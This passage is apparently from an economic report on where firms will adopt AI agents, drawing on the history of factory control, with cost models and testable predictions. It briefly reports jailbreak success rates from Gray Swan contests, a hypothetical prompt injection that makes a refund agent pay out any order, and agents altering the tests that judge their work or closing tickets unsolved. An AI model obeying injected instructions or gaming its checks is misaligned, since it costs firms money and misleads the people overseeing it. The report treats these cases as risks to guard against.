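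Attackers can also keep trying. In another public contest that Gray Swan held in November 2026, participants broke the most resistant model's safeguards on 0.3 percent of attempts and the least resistant model's on 11.4 percent. Even at 0.3 percent, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 26 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A low failure rate therefore protects a firm less against a persistent attacker than against honest mistakes, unless the firm notices and blocks the repeated attempts.

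Firms can limit the damage an agent can do by restricting what it can access. The retailer Williams-Sonoma, which uses Agentforce for a shopping assistant called Olive, told VentureBeat that it separates the language model from the systems that hold customer and order data. A customer who tricks Olive may get it to write something embarrassing, but the model cannot search other customers' orders.

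## Does industrial history predict demand for AI agents?

Firms now restrict AI agents much as ENEOS restricted its learned controller, with fixed limits on what the system can touch and people ready to intervene. The resemblance suggests that the history of factory control could predict where firms will want agents. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. Firms kept scripts where tasks were stable and errors were costly.
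2. They used learned control mainly for residual tasks, and kept it within operating limits.
3. AI agents involve the same trade-offs between set-up cost, flexibility and errors.
4. Firms will weigh those trade-offs as they did before.

If all four hold, demand for agents should come first in varied work that people now do, where someone can check the result and undo a mistake. Scripts should remain in use for stable, high-volume work. This prediction covers only the order of adoption, so it could be right even if agents spread ten times faster than PLCs did.

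### Why firms kept their scripts

PID controllers run nearly all regulatory loops, mostly in equipment that seldom changes, which fits the claim that firms use scripts for stable tasks. But General Motors, which rewired its lines every year for new models, also kept scripted control, because the PLC made scripts cheaper to rewrite. Stability matters mainly because it keeps specification costs down. If something else lowers those costs, firms can keep using scripts for changing tasks too.

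Costly errors are also less of a barrier than the premise suggests. ENEOS let a learned policy run a distillation column, where a mistake can be expensive, because fixed limits and alarms could stop the worst outcomes. The losses that matter to a buyer are the ones those safeguards don't prevent.

Some evidence also comes from outside industry. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor helped compile a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, reports that most of these systems use decades-old statistics, usually regression on a few hand-picked inputs. These rules are fitted to data, so they count as learned under this report's definitions. The organisations were willing to use learned rules, but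 they mostly chose ones a person could read.

For example, Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in the company's internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Because doctors treat sepsis with antibiotics, a prescription was a good sign of sepsis in old records, but it didn't help to identify patients nobody had diagnosed yet. If the tool had been a short list of rules, someone reading it would probably have spotted the mistake.

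The premise needs rewording because firms kept scripts where someone could write a good one at a reasonable price. They also cared more about being able to read the rule when mistakes could hurt people.

### Residual work is a very large category in an office

The claim that learned control went mainly to residual tasks rests on few cases. ENEOS's column supports it. BCOOLER counts against it, because it beat tuned scripts at cooling buildings. The claim about limits is better supported, since both systems had them.

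The term "residual" is also less informative in an office than in a chemical plant. At Yokkaichi, the residual task was two valves on an otherwise automated column. In an office, people answer letters, negotiate with suppliers and repair code, and scripts have never done most of this work. Predicting that agents will start with residual work therefore rules out very little. The prediction that they will start with residual work someone can check and undo is more useful.

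### How agents change the costs

A learned controller usually needs data and training for one site. The supplier of a general language model has already trained it and spreads the cost over many customers. In the earlier worked example, the learned controller cost $150,000 to set up and broke even with a script at about 33 variants. Suppose an agent costs $30,000 to set up, has the same error rate and cost per variant, and needs five cents' worth of model calls for each decision. Over a million decisions, the break-even is

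$$V^* = \frac{10{,}000 + 50{,}000 + 20{,}000}{5{,}000 - 500} \approx 18$$

where the numerator adds the extra set-up cost, the model calls and the extra errors. With ten million decisions, the calls and errors cost ten times as much and the break-even rises to about 158 variants. The factory controller's break-even would rise only to 73, because a small neural network costs almost nothing to run. A general model therefore makes agents better suited to varied work, while high volume favours scripts even more than it did in factories.

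The $30,000 figure may be optimistic. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) points out that much of what a job requires is specific to one company, and at the time he saw no robust way for models to learn it. He describes a biologist who looks at slides and decides whether a dot is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or just looks like one. An AI researcher told her that a model could easily learn this. But the answer depends on how her laboratory prepares its slides, and no laboratory would build a training pipeline for every such small task.

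### Models improve within months

Industrial history is a poor guide to when firms will adopt AI agents, because the technology now changes much faster. GM kept its first PLC for more than ten years, whereas suppliers replace language models every few months. Anthropic reported that its coding agent's success rate on its staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. A firm that rightly rejects an agent may therefore have good reason to adopt it six months later.

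Frequent model changes also make earlier evidence of reliability less useful. Suppose a firm wants to be 95 percent confident that an agent makes a serious payment error on fewer than one job in 100,000. By the earlier rule for failure-free testing, it needs 300,000 jobs without such an error, which takes six months at 50,000 jobs a month. If the supplier changes the model every four months, no version runs long enough to complete the test. Better average performance doesn't solve this, because a new model can fail on jobs the old one handled. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper, co-written by Kapoor and Narayanan, that proposes measuring agents' reliability separately from their accuracy because reliability has lagged.

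### Some actions can be undone

A programmer can reverse a bad code change in seconds, while a plant operator can't rescue a spoiled batch by reopening a valve. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* examined millions of interactions with the company's products. Only 0.8 percent of the agents' actions appeared irreversible, according to a summary by the software company Cosmic.

That is a small share of actions, but it could affect a large share of jobs. If each job took 50 actions and the irreversible ones fell at random, a third of jobs would include at least one. Irreversible actions probably cluster in certain tasks, such as emailing customers. The clearest examples are payments and disclosures. A firm may never recover money that a fraudster has transferred elsewhere, and it can't make someone forget a medical record they have read.

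Firms can also make some actions reversible by design, as the Knight First Amendment Institute essay recommends. For example, a firm could hold every payment for 24 hours. The delay is a drawback, and the hold helps only if someone reviews the payments during that time.

### Agents can write their own replacements

A neural network that controls a column can't write a ladder program to take over from it. An agent can do a job many times and then write ordinary code for the routine cases. If the code costs $W$ to write and check, the agent costs $r_a$ a job and the code costs $r_s$, then replacing the agent pays when the number of jobs before the task next changes, $n$, satisfies

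$$n > \frac{W}{r_a - r_s}$$

If $W$ is $2,000, the agent costs 30 cents a job and the code costs almost nothing to run, the threshold is about 6,700 jobs. A firm with 10,000 jobs a month recovers the $2,000 in about three weeks. A firm with 1,000 jobs a month needs nearly seven months, so if the task changes twice a year, it should keep the agent.

This difference affects the conclusion most, because a firm's first use of an agent may be a poor guide to its later use. Once an agent succeeds at a stable task, the firm has a reason to stop paying for it. The same firm may still want agents to write the next script and repair the old ones. Fixed code also remains in use around learned models elsewhere. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, learned models power social media recommendations, but the code people wrote around them can run to about a million lines.

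### Faults that reach many firms at once

Two plants with separately trained controllers are unlikely to suffer the same software fault on the same day. But thousands of firms may use one supplier's model, so an update that makes the model misread European dates could affect all of them within hours.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1 percent chance a year of losing $100,000. It expects to pay $1 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will rarely pay more than $2 million. If they all come from the same fault, it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $100 million in the other. Each firm's average loss is the same in both cases, so a firm may ignore the difference. The insurer can't ignore it, and may refuse to sell cover that a firm would expect to be cheap based on its own average loss.

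### Gaming the measure of success

A reinforcement learning controller can also exploit a badly chosen reward, but the policy at Yokkaichi could move only two valves, so it had few ways to do this. An agent that can edit files and run programs may be able to change the test that judges its work, and Gray Swan's trials found models doing similar things. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) adds that agents act with less human oversight than chatbots, which leaves them more room to misread what a user wants.

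The usual answer is to limit the agent's access, which can keep the test out of its reach but doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing. "Checkable" in the conclusion therefore has to mean that someone can check the result in a way the agent can't influence. Many tasks that look easy to check don't meet this condition. For example, a support agent scored on closed tickets can close them without solving the customers' problems.

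### Firms may not choose as process engineers did

ENEOS had operators approve its policy's suggestions for six months before giving the policy control. Some executives have been less patient with AI. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) cites a survey of over 1,000 executives in which 21 percent had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, but only 2 percent had made large cuts because of AI they had put to use.

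Firms have misjudged automation before. GM bought robots faster than it could use them, and Tesla had to remove some of its own. The premise that firms will weigh the trade-offs of agents as they did with earlier automation is more plausible if it allows for similarly expensive errors. In the first few years, firms may assign agents to the wrong tasks because a chief executive wants to announce that the company is using them.

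Employees sometimes adopt AI without any decision by their firm. Installing a PLC required a purchase order and an electrician, but an employee can open a chatbot without asking anyone. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace. It cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and says this use has mostly bypassed their institutions.

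Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* gives a less dramatic picture of how doctors use AI. In an American Medical Association survey, about 12 percent of doctors said in 2024 that they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent in 2023. Most doctors used AI for something, but that included transcribing dictated notes. The two surveys seem to have asked about different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. Neither survey describes anything like giving an agent control of a patient's treatment.

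### The case for slow diffusion

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) sorts forecasts about AI and jobs into three loose groups and finds that they rest on different assumptions, including how fast AI improves, how fast firms adopt it and how well it can substitute for workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect big economic effects to take decades. They distinguish between inventing an AI method, building a product with it and reorganising work around the product. A breakthrough speeds up invention but may do little to speed up product development or the reorganisation of work.

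The productivity benefits of electrification took nearly 40 years to appear after Edison's first central power station opened. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned the layout of their buildings and the work inside them. AT&T's slow change from operators to dial telephones is a similar example.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best recent evidence comes from software, where firms adopted AI quickly and face few regulatory barriers. They describe research on 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, where AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30 percent more releases. They explain the gap by dividing the job into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something the team can answer for. AI has sped up the building far more than the other two.

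If AI made a fraction $p$ of the work instant and left the rest unchanged, output would be multiplied by $1/(1-p)$, so a 30 percent rise in releases implies that $p$ is about 0.23. Earlier studies found that developers spent between 9 and 61 percent of their time coding, so 23 percent is believable. If each release now contains more, the 30 percent understates the gain.

### The case for drop-in workers

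Other researchers expect AI agents that firms would bring in much like new employees, without redesigning the work. The Carnegie Endowment calls these agents "drop-in remote workers", a phrase associated with Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024).

Patel argues that models earned little outside coding in 2025 because they still couldn't do the work, and he dismisses the slow diffusion explanation as "cope". Companies hire people all the time, he says, and a truly capable agent would be easier to bring in than a person because it could read the company's messages and documents within minutes. Hiring is also risky because bad candidates are hard to spot, whereas a firm could run another copy of an agent it had already vetted.

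The strongest evidence for this side is how quickly people take up agents that are good enough. Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity more than doubled in the months after late 2025, and that users of its coding agent spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. That is half a working week, though these are heavy users of one product. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites a study of American adults in August 2024 in which most people who used generative AI did so infrequently, and its use accounted for at most 3.5 percent of work hours.

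The comparison with hiring also exposes a weakness in the industrial analogy. AT&T's switches took over only one of its operators' many tasks, so the company had to reorganise the rest. A capable agent could take over all the tasks in a job as they stand, which would remove much of the cost of reorganising.

New employees, like agents, take time to learn a firm's habits, but a firm knows what to do when an employee makes a mistake. It can discipline the employee, and its insurance was written with employees in mind. Copies of an agent can also all share the same blind spot, which 10,000 employees would not. These problems with agents don't go away as agents become more capable, though greater reliability would make them less serious.

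Another proposal, from the blogger theahura (2026) in *AI is not a normal technology*, is to pay people to let AI companies record their work, then train the next model on the recordings. This resembles the record-playback machine tools that General Electric abandoned, but a model can generalise from many recordings, while a tape could only repeat one.

### What would settle the disagreement

Slow adoption so far is weak evidence for either side. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor move too quickly from gradual impact to the conclusion that AI resembles past technologies, since the impact may be gradual only at first. This objection seems right, because a technology that takes 40 years to spread can look similar in its early months to one that takes five.

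Neither side denies that AI is improving fast. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan discuss Google's report in May 2026 that a team of agents had built an operating system for $916.92. They accept the growing evidence that agents can work for very long periods on certain tasks. They also point out that the "single prompt" behind the operating system ran to many thousands of lines, so somebody or something had put a lot of work into specifying the task.

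By November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expected capabilities to keep improving quickly but still thought people and organisations would limit the pace of change. They saw a growing gap between tasks with easily verified results and open-ended tasks.

The answer depends mainly on what happens once agents can learn a firm's particular ways on the job. In late 2025, Patel thought agents might need another five to ten years to do this as well as people. Alexander (2026), in *My AI Opinions*, gives a 50 percent chance that AI will be able to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs by 2034. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says his framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example because AI begins to improve itself. If one arrives, the history of valves and telephone exchanges may stop being useful within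 a decade. Until then, the two sides disagree mostly about speed, and both could accept that agents will first take on work that can be checked and reversed.

### Three tasks

A company receives 20,000 invoices a month and compares each with an order and a delivery record. A script matches 17,000 exactly. The other 3,000 don't match, for example because a supplier billed by the box when the order was by the item, or delivered half the goods. Clerks resolve these at $3 each, or $9,000 a month.

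An agent could process the 3,000 exceptions at 30 cents each and pass the 600 hardest to a clerk, for a total cost of $2,700. If it wrongly approves 1 percent of the rest, at $100 an error, the cost rises to $5,100 and the company still saves $3,900 a month. Giving the agent the 17,000 easy invoices as well would cost another $5,100 and wipe out the saving. The company should also deny the agent access to the payment system and let the existing approval rules release the money. After a few months, the agent could write rules for the suppliers that always bill by the box, so that fewer invoices become exceptions.

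An agent handling customer refunds can work out what the customer wants and leave the rest to ordinary code, as with Engine's booking cancellations. The refund policy is easy to write down: the order must exist, the customer must ask within 30 days, and the refund can't exceed the price.

Fixed limits matter more here than with invoices because some customers will try to fool the agent. Suppose someone posts a message online that gets the agent to refund any order, and 500 people use it to claim $200 each before staff notice. The company loses $100,000. If the code pauses refunds after $5,000 of unusual claims, the company loses about $5,000. The company also can't always take back what the agent says. Air Canada had to pay for what its chatbot told a customer, so the agent needs limits on what it can promise as well as on what it can pay.

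In software repair, an agent can work on a separate copy of the code, run tests and give a programmer a proposed repair. The work is varied, highly paid people do it now, tests catch many errors, and the team can reverse a bad change. These conditions all favour an agent, but human review still takes time. In one set of open-source projects that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, only 44 percent of agent-written code survived into what users committed. If a programmer spent 15 minutes reviewing each proposed repair and accepted 44 percent of them, each accepted repair would take about 34 minutes of review. That still saves time if writing the repair by hand takes two hours.

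Software development accounts for nearly half of agents' actions through Anthropic's service for developers, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Cosmic reports 9.1 percent for back-office automation and 4.0 percent for finance and accounting. These figures fit the argument but don't independently confirm it, because they were known before anyone wrote the argument down. Another possible explanation is that programmers, who build the agents, started with their own work.

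### Predictions that could fail

A fairer test would use future results. If the argument is right, the following should be visible by the end of 2028.

| Prediction | What to measure | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Firms first extend the runs of agents whose mistakes they can undo | Steps between human checks, by task | Runs grow just as fast for payments as for code repair |
| Firms turn routine agent work into fixed code | Share of jobs that finish without a model choosing the steps | The share stays flat on stable tasks above the break-even volume |
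| Insurers reward limits on agents | Premiums, exclusions and caps on cover | Terms are the same with and without limits |
| Reversible work goes to agents first | Adoption in otherwise similar tasks | Reversibility makes no difference |

The prediction is about the gap between tasks. A general increase in steps would be weak evidence for either side, because both expect better models to run for longer.

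The share of work that firms turn into code also depends on the price of model calls. If that price fell by 90 percent, the break-even volume in the earlier example would rise from about 6,700 jobs to 67,000, and many firms would be right to keep their agents. Researchers should therefore count only tasks whose volume is above the break-even at current prices. If firms kept using agents for those tasks, either writing and checking the code would cost more than it seems or flexibility would be worth more than it seems.

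Insurance is a useful test because insurers lose money if they misjudge the risk. If the argument is right, insurers should charge less to a firm that caps payments, keeps logs and tells them before changing models. They should also limit total claims from one supplier's fault. If insurers instead treated agents like ordinary employees, with no special conditions, that would be strong evidence for the drop-in view.

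The best way to test whether reversibility matters is to compare two steps of the same job, such as preparing a payment and releasing it, or drafting a letter and sending it. The same staff do both steps and the same model could too, which rules out most other explanations for differences in timing. Firms already trust employees with irreversible steps, so if agents really are like remote workers, firms should give them those steps soon after the reversible ones. If firms hand over both steps within a few months of each other, factory history will have been a poor predictor.
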